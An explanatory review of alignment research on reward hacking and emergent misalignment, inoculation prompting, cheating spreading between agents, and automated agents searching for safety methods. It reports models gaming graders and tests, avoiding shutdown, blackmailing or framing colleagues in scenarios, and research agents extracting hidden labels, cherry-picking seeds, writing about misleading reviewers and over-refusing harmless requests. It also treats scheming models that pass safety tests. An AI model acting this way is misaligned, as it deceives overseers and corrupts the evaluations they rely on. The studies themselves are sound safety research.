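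MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which is called *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. The method worked much less well when the team added the permission to finished transcripts and trained the model to imitate them. Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting in training Claude.

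### Reproductions with open models

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training, so two teams rebuilt the experiment with public models. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Jose and Stastny trained one with 70 billion parameters (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

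| Study | Wider misalignment after learning to cheat | Effect of inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Strong, across their tests | Cut it by 75–90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Uneven, mostly on two tests | No clear benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Clear increase | Reduced it to about the level of models that never cheated |

In the most extreme run without hints in the prompt, Golechha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model framed its colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the rates were 39% and 3.5%. The team had replaced the original graders with a stricter one because the originals counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned, so the lower rates of misaligned answers may partly reflect better measurement.

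The two reproductions' results differ on inoculation, and the first tested it with only one run per prompt. Together, they make it likely that cheating can cause wider misalignment in experiments outside Anthropic, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test.

### Small and harmless cheats

Learning to cheat in minor ways can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate more than a thousand examples of cheating the grader on low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models went on to game new tasks and to prefer graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although nothing in the examples was harmful. Not every model showed this wider misalignment, and the training set consisted of cheating, whereas a developer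 would normally have only a few such examples among many honest ones.

A few examples of cheating in the training data can be enough to make a model cheat often on programming tasks. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had a stronger model write about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles set as coding tasks. They kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, which makes this set-up more natural than most. After being trained to imitate these solutions and then rewarded for passing the tests, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of the puzzles.

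On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the share of the model's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. These cheats took a different form from those in training, so the model had probably learned something broader than a particular trick. Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating on the puzzles near zero. Khalifa and colleagues did not test tasks outside programming, and some of their models never learned to cheat much.

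### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also pick up cheating without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that an honest solution would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

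To test whether the cheating carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem that showed no teammates' work. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on what was still in the conversation, which makes sense because the models' weights never changed.

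The spread also depended on the problem and the model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem in the same experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so the study shows cheating spreading to new programming tasks but does not test whether it spreads to advice or conversation.

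The agents may have copied accepted cheats because they took acceptance as permission. When one sentence explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence, although the group without it also differed in working as part of a team. Seeing a cheat may also have shown agents how to pass, since 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

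### Misalignment that depends on context

The gap between chat and agentic tests may be part of a more general problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as code.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered "How do I make a quick buck?" harmlessly every time, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. These answers weren't about poisoning fish, so the narrow cue triggered broader bad behavior than the training examples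 contained.

Later safety training worked much better on a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, where 70% of the problem remained. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, though that was still about ten times the rate without it.

Inoculation prompts can themselves trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that explained why the answers were wrong. When they repeated that prompt during testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on written reasoning also reduced the problem in a different model. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own responses,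 and Anthropic's runs included reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better in those runs. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that an inoculated trait could occasionally appear in ordinary answers.

Even a model that was not trained to misbehave may act less safely with tools than it does in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in areas such as finance and healthcare, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. The lowest figure makes that model look safer than it was, because it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe. The requests in the tool setting also named particular tools, so the models' access to tools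 was not the only difference between the two settings.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a similar gap in six leading models. They suggest that models choose words and actions through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the choice of words. If so, some of the misalignment on Anthropic's agentic tests may have remained because the safety training never covered tool use, whatever originally caused the misalignment.

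*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even good training data can cause misalignment, because behavior that is right in one domain can carry over to another where it is wrong. General alignment tests don't detect this problem. Adding general alignment data does little to fix it, but adding examples from the affected domain helps substantially.

### A bad self-image or a set of habits

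One explanation for the wider misalignment is that the model goes from learning "I am a model doing bad things" to learning "I am a bad model", as Golechha and colleagues describe it. During pretraining, the model learned that those who cheat often do other bad things, so learning to cheat makes it more likely to act like that sort of character.

Inoculation is the best evidence that the wider misalignment depends on what the cheating means to the model. When the training prompt permits cheating, the model still cheats, but the wider misalignment mostly disappears. A simple habit of exploiting tests should spread about equally with or without permission. However, inoculation could also work by tying the bad behavior to the prompt, as the triggered answers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments suggest.

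The alternative explanation is that a model learns habits, which similar contexts then trigger. This fits the fish recipes and Vaid's fresh agents, but it doesn't explain why a coding cue would make a model praise dictators. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Training can create a bad character that appears only in some contexts, and how widely it appears depends on the model, the examples and the later safety training.

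A model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to which of these has happened. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, so changing what it said about cheating had not removed the link between cheating and other bad behavior.

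These experiments are artificial. Researchers supplied the cheats or introduced the first cheating model, and most experiments used only a few tricks, which a model could memorize. The tests are often melodramatic stories about blackmail or framing a colleague, and a model may treat them as fiction. When Golechha and colleagues told one misaligned model that it was being evaluated, it behaved better, so the measured rates may understate how often it would misbehave when it didn't suspect a test. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a deployed model would misbehave, but the experiments do show that a model can test well in one setting and badly in another.

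### Why good behavior sometimes spreads too

Anthropic later found that safety training can carry over from chat to agentic tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. They concluded that it happened mainly because nearly all the safety training had been chat without tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those chat tasks substantially reduced the problem, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

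They also compared kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4, using three agentic tests that covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misaligned behavior (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning for the action | About 3 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1 |

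The advice data was the least like the tests. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model explained how to think about the choice. The dataset had only 3 million tokens, and matching its result with scenarios like the tests took about 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment, whereas training close to the tests had mostly improved behaviour on the tests themselves.

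This is positive transfer from a fuzzy task to a fairly crisp one, whereas developers who train on mathematics and code hope for transfer in the opposite direction. It suggests that behaviour spreads further when training conveys a reason or a character than when it shows only the right action. The model's existing associations also matter. Stories about admirable AI systems also reduced misalignment, perhaps because they gave the model a better character to imitate, while Jose and Stastny's documents had to overturn an association the model already had.

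Dispositions may also transfer more easily than skills. A model that can already frame a colleague, or behave honestly, only has to become more inclined to do so, and that change can spread quickly because it draws on knowledge the model already has. Giving better advice about the tax fraud also requires judging how much loyalty should count, and a change in inclination doesn't supply that judgement. This would explain why learning to cheat on code can affect a model's conduct in many settings while practice at coding does less for its judgement, though nobody has tested the two kinds of transfer side by side.

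The woman's question about her brother would fit well into the advice dataset. Claude rewrote each answer in that dataset to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%. The tests could show that the model had stopped blackmailing people, but not that it had given good advice to the users who asked for it. If the constitution gave family loyalty too much weight, the same training might spread that mistake just as efficiently.

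## AI systems that search for alignment methods by improving a score

Kutasov and colleagues chose several kinds of training data themselves and measured which worked best. AI agents can now do this work, proposing a method, training a model with it, reading the score and trying again, hundreds of times in a few days. But they need a score to work from. A company could set agents to reduce how often a model blackmails people in a fixed set of scenarios, but it couldn't set them to improve the advice to the woman with the brother until somebody had found a way to score that advice.

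Automated search could enlarge task selection bias. In earlier work, measurability mainly influenced where researchers tested a method. In automated search, it also determines which problems get the extra work and which methods the agents keep, because they select for higher scores. Some of the gains will be specific to the test, and some will be luck. If agents tried 150 equally good methods and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would overstate that method's true performance by about 8 points on average.

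### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong training. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one in choosing the better of two chat responses, and the agents had to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents worked separately but could read one another's findings and code. They did not have the true labels and sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

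The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by tuning four known methods.

The test was fairly demanding, because it included comparisons from sources that the student hadn't trained on. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect searching on the test data. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Wen and colleagues still recommend trying any method found this way on new datasets.

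Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on judging solutions to mathematics problems and on judging code. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still scored about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. They explain that this idea relies heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which are much less accurate on code.

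Wen and colleagues started the search on chat comparisons and kept mathematics and code, which are more clear-cut, for the transfer tests because the agents found too many ways to get the answers on them without using the weak supervisor at all. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually right. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions, or grouped the solutions by which model had written them. Methods that used such patterns also did well on the harder held-out problems, so an ordinary out-of-distribution test didn't expose them. Such shortcuts were less of a problem on chat comparisons, presumably because no program can check which of two replies people will prefer. A fuzzy task with labels may therefore be better than mathematics for developing methods for tasks without a verifier.

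The closest thing to a practical test was a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training and its own comparisons of helpful responses. The idea they tried had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. It treats each weak label as evidence that could be wrong and weighs it against the strong model's own leaning. Suppose that the weak label favors response B, that such labels are right 60% of the time, and that the strong model gives A an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

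(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the student trains towards A, against the label. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the result is 42% and the weak label stands.

On Sonnet 4, the method gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's leanings on the production comparisons were too weak to correct the labels much, as in the 52% case. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those leanings badly, because they only had the model choose A or B in a single token. One trial of one idea is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, but most of the gain disappeared when the models and data changed, even though the task was the same kind as in the search.

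### Ten failures, with several benchmarks for each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took more precautions against overfitting. They ran ten searches, each aimed at one way a small open model misbehaves. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers.

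For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. With fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.43. An agent that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero, so it can't get a high score by doing very well on one and ignoring the others.

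Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method in each search:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67 |
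| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26 |

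For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the others. These benchmarks are all supposed to measure the same failure, and all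 of them have scores. Task selection bias can therefore be about as large as possible even when none of the tasks are fuzzy.

With several benchmarks, the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents saw. The one for prompt injection switched to testing tool-using agents, while the one for power seeking used new games from the same collection. The methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

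The most open-ended test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to draw out bad behavior. A judge, here the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ran the conversation, rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved these ratings for almost every failure. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the same searches:

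| Petri rating (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit results came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Above the middle, the search score kept rising but the audit results barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern. Such a pattern would, however, be consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that optimizing harder for a proxy eventually stopped improving summaries.

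One of the sycophancy benchmarks has questions similar to the woman's. They come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The winning method closed 33% of the gap on this benchmark, compared with 68% on one about giving honest feedback on users' work. The third benchmark asks factual questions on which the user suggests an answer. The geometric mean across the three was 26%, so the method must have closed less than 10% of the gap on the third, even though it has the clearest right answers. The Reddit benchmark also scores a model by whether it sides with the forum's users. That shows whether the model flatters people, but it is a doubtful standard for what somebody should do about a relative.

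### What the checks missed

The agents could have made a model safer by making it less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics or instruction following. This check was loose because, with 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance on its own, so every method passed. Testing each method separately can't detect a small drop that nearly all of them share. If the ten tests were independent, all ten would fall by chance only once in 1,024 times. They aren't fully independent, because they share the same prompts and only five untrained models, but drops of this size in the same direction are still very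 unlikely to be luck. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

Longer searches show that agents will push a side effect as far as a check allows. In one week-long search, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun refusing too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed scored 21.6, and its refusals were exactly at the limit. Without that limit, the search would have selected a much less helpful model, and the reported gain would have been more than twice as large. Researchers can't set such a limit for side effects they haven't thought to measure.

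Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent, a slightly weaker model called Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the agent as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the normal procedure.

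That comparison is biased in the agent's favor. The 65% is a Petri score, the same score the agent was trying to improve, so this trial had no separate test like the ones for the small models. The normal procedure also had to prepare Opus 4.8 for far more than ten kinds of failure. The trial is still impressive because it shows that a weaker model can, with few resources, improve a stronger one on the failures that an audit covers.

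The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each attempt in the main study took about half an hour of training, and a search that needed days per attempt could try far fewer methods.

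### From scores to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest, capable agents could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system. They are concerned about scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden objective.

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an overall safety assessment, meaning a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that it is scheming.
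2. Making that estimate takes judgements that people get systematically wrong, so agents that learn from human approval will get them wrong too.
3. The errors share causes, so they don't cancel out when developers combine many results. In AI research they may also be more alike, and harder to notice, than in human research.
4. Developers can't safely deploy the model to find out whether they were right.

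In the August study, agents made their models less deceptive on several benchmarks, but people had to choose the ten failures and decide which benchmarks measured them. Someone would also have to decide what a better audit score implies about a much more capable model. These decisions require judgement because there are no known correct answers to check them against.

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Leike points out in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made large parts of the field measurable, with PGR for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for finished models. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric and refining it until it is hard to exploit.

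These replies seem right about individual experiments. Other researchers can repeat Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark test and see whether the gain disappears again. The replies are less convincing about the final assessment, because people can misjudge what the experiments imply together even if each one is sound. Rubrics have the same problem, since someone has to decide whether the rubric measures safety.

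### Evidence that fails together

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate how much this can matter with invented numbers, suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. An honest model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests were independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and ten passes would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

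Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes everything. Its chance of ten passes becomes

0.1 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. Running a hundred tests of the same kind instead of ten would leave it at 9%. More tests can't correct an error that they all share, just as more mathematics problems can't correct the bias from testing only on mathematics.

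There is good evidence that AI models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then the error of their average has variance

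σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*.

Averaging three such models reduces the variance by only 15%, and adding more models could never reduce it by more than 23%. Averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%. The difference may be exaggerated, because the human range comes from older research, and an event that surprises everyone produces correlated errors even among people who think independently.

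Better models may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more errors. The evidence conflicts on whether using another company's model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers share errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that even a different kind of automatic grader made largely the same mistakes as language models.

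These results come from forecasts, test questions and grading, but the Anthropic studies provide some evidence from alignment research itself. In the April study, agents that weren't given different starting points soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. In the August study, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas on jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

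Agents can choose the same technique without making the same mistake, and the August scores kept rising as the proposals converged. Human researchers follow fashions too, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves mention the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through an ether. There is good evidence that agents' errors will overlap, but the claim that they will overlap *more* than human researchers' errors relies mainly on analogy with other tasks.

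### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a scheming test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

The record on detecting cheating is mixed so far. Wen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in ways that none of them had predicted. In August, an AI monitor read the agents' reasoning and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and in some it had written openly about misleading the reviewer. None of them became a winning method. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents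 weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Cheating is easier to detect than honest misjudgement. If an agent extracts hidden labels, reviewers can find evidence in its commands. But when an agent sincerely overrates an experiment's importance, they have only its argument to judge, and a reviewer with the same blind spot will accept it.

### Learning from failure

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains why alignment may lack this protection. Safer ways of getting feedback are often less direct. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish avoids that risk, but may reveal little about how the drug affects patients.

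Research on making AI more capable gets reasonably direct and safe feedback. It's hard to tell whether a research idea is good, but researchers can eventually see whether it improves benchmark scores. A company can even judge a fuzzy product, such as a document about its culture, by its effect on profit. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence and then correct its training after a catastrophe. Griffin calls tasks like aligning a superintelligence "unsafe to verify". A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong makes a similar contrast, adding that capabilities researchers can recover from failure and try again.

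This obstacle is different from fuzziness. Whether a superintelligence would seize power if given the chance may have a clear yes-or-no answer, but finding out by giving it the chance would be dangerous.

The point is much weaker for today's failures. A company can release a model that is somewhat sycophantic, learn from complaints and fix the next one. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned on automated audits between May and November 2025, and that simple changes to the training data were often enough. Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can test their methods reliably on models weaker than people. Their argument applies to a model that can recognize a test and has reason to behave well until failure would be irreversible. A long record of good behavior is weak evidence that such a model is honest, because a scheming model would have the same record.

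Leike answers that people need only build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, then let it work out how to align a superintelligence. Since its work would be at a human level, experts could still read and check it. This makes the first step easier, but the argument by Bowkis and colleagues applies even to a trustworthy agent, because they set scheming aside. If experts and agents misjudge the same evidence, checking the agent's work will not reveal the mistake.

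The argument shows that an assessment can be misleading and gives good reasons to expect overconfidence. It doesn't show how likely a disaster is, which depends on how strongly the errors correlate and how much safety margin developers demand.

### Can the search reach fuzzy work?

Anthropic replies in its account of the April study that a search on a measurable problem could produce methods for problems that nobody can measure. If agents discovered weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use them to train models for fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. People would supply imperfect judgements of project plans, and a strong model trained on those judgements would learn to judge plans better than the people do.

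This is a serious possibility, and the search's success on chat preferences, which are fuzzy, supports it. But developers couldn't compute a PGR on project plans, because that requires true labels, so they would have to decide whether to trust the method there based on its record elsewhere. So far, that record includes one idea that worked to very different degrees on mathematics and code, one that failed on code, and one that made no clear difference to Sonnet 4. A method that scored well in twenty varied domains, including several the agents had never worked on, would deserve more trust.

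Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty about any easier task used for training. Researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design a better test. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model may become very good at predicting inaccurate results.

Leike suggests getting around models' poor research judgement by having agents try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. Replication would remove lucky results like those produced by a search over 150 methods, but an error built into the benchmark would recur in every replication.

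Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing agents on completed research, which could show how well the agents handle fuzzy work. Researchers would give an agent a project's early notes, meeting records and code, then compare its next decisions and conclusions with what the human team did and found. The project must be newer than the agent's training data, so using older models would make more projects eligible. Sandwiching would cover tasks that only experts can judge. To test how agents combine evidence, researchers could have them forecast sets of related events and check whether the forecasts account for the connections between those events.

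Another of their proposals is for one team to instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team looks for them with AI help. The results can be scored without agreement on what is true about alignment, because the first team knows which errors it planted. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make unintentionally, so the detection rate would be only a rough guide to how many unintentional errors the second team would catch.

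Tests on completed research also have a selection problem, because a project with a known outcome is usually one whose question turned out to have a clear answer. The tests would leave out projects that ended in disagreement, or that the team abandoned without knowing why they failed, although these may be more like a safety assessment. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing at random from all the projects a laboratory started. Human teams rarely record everything they start, but Wen and colleagues note that their agents log every failed attempt by default.
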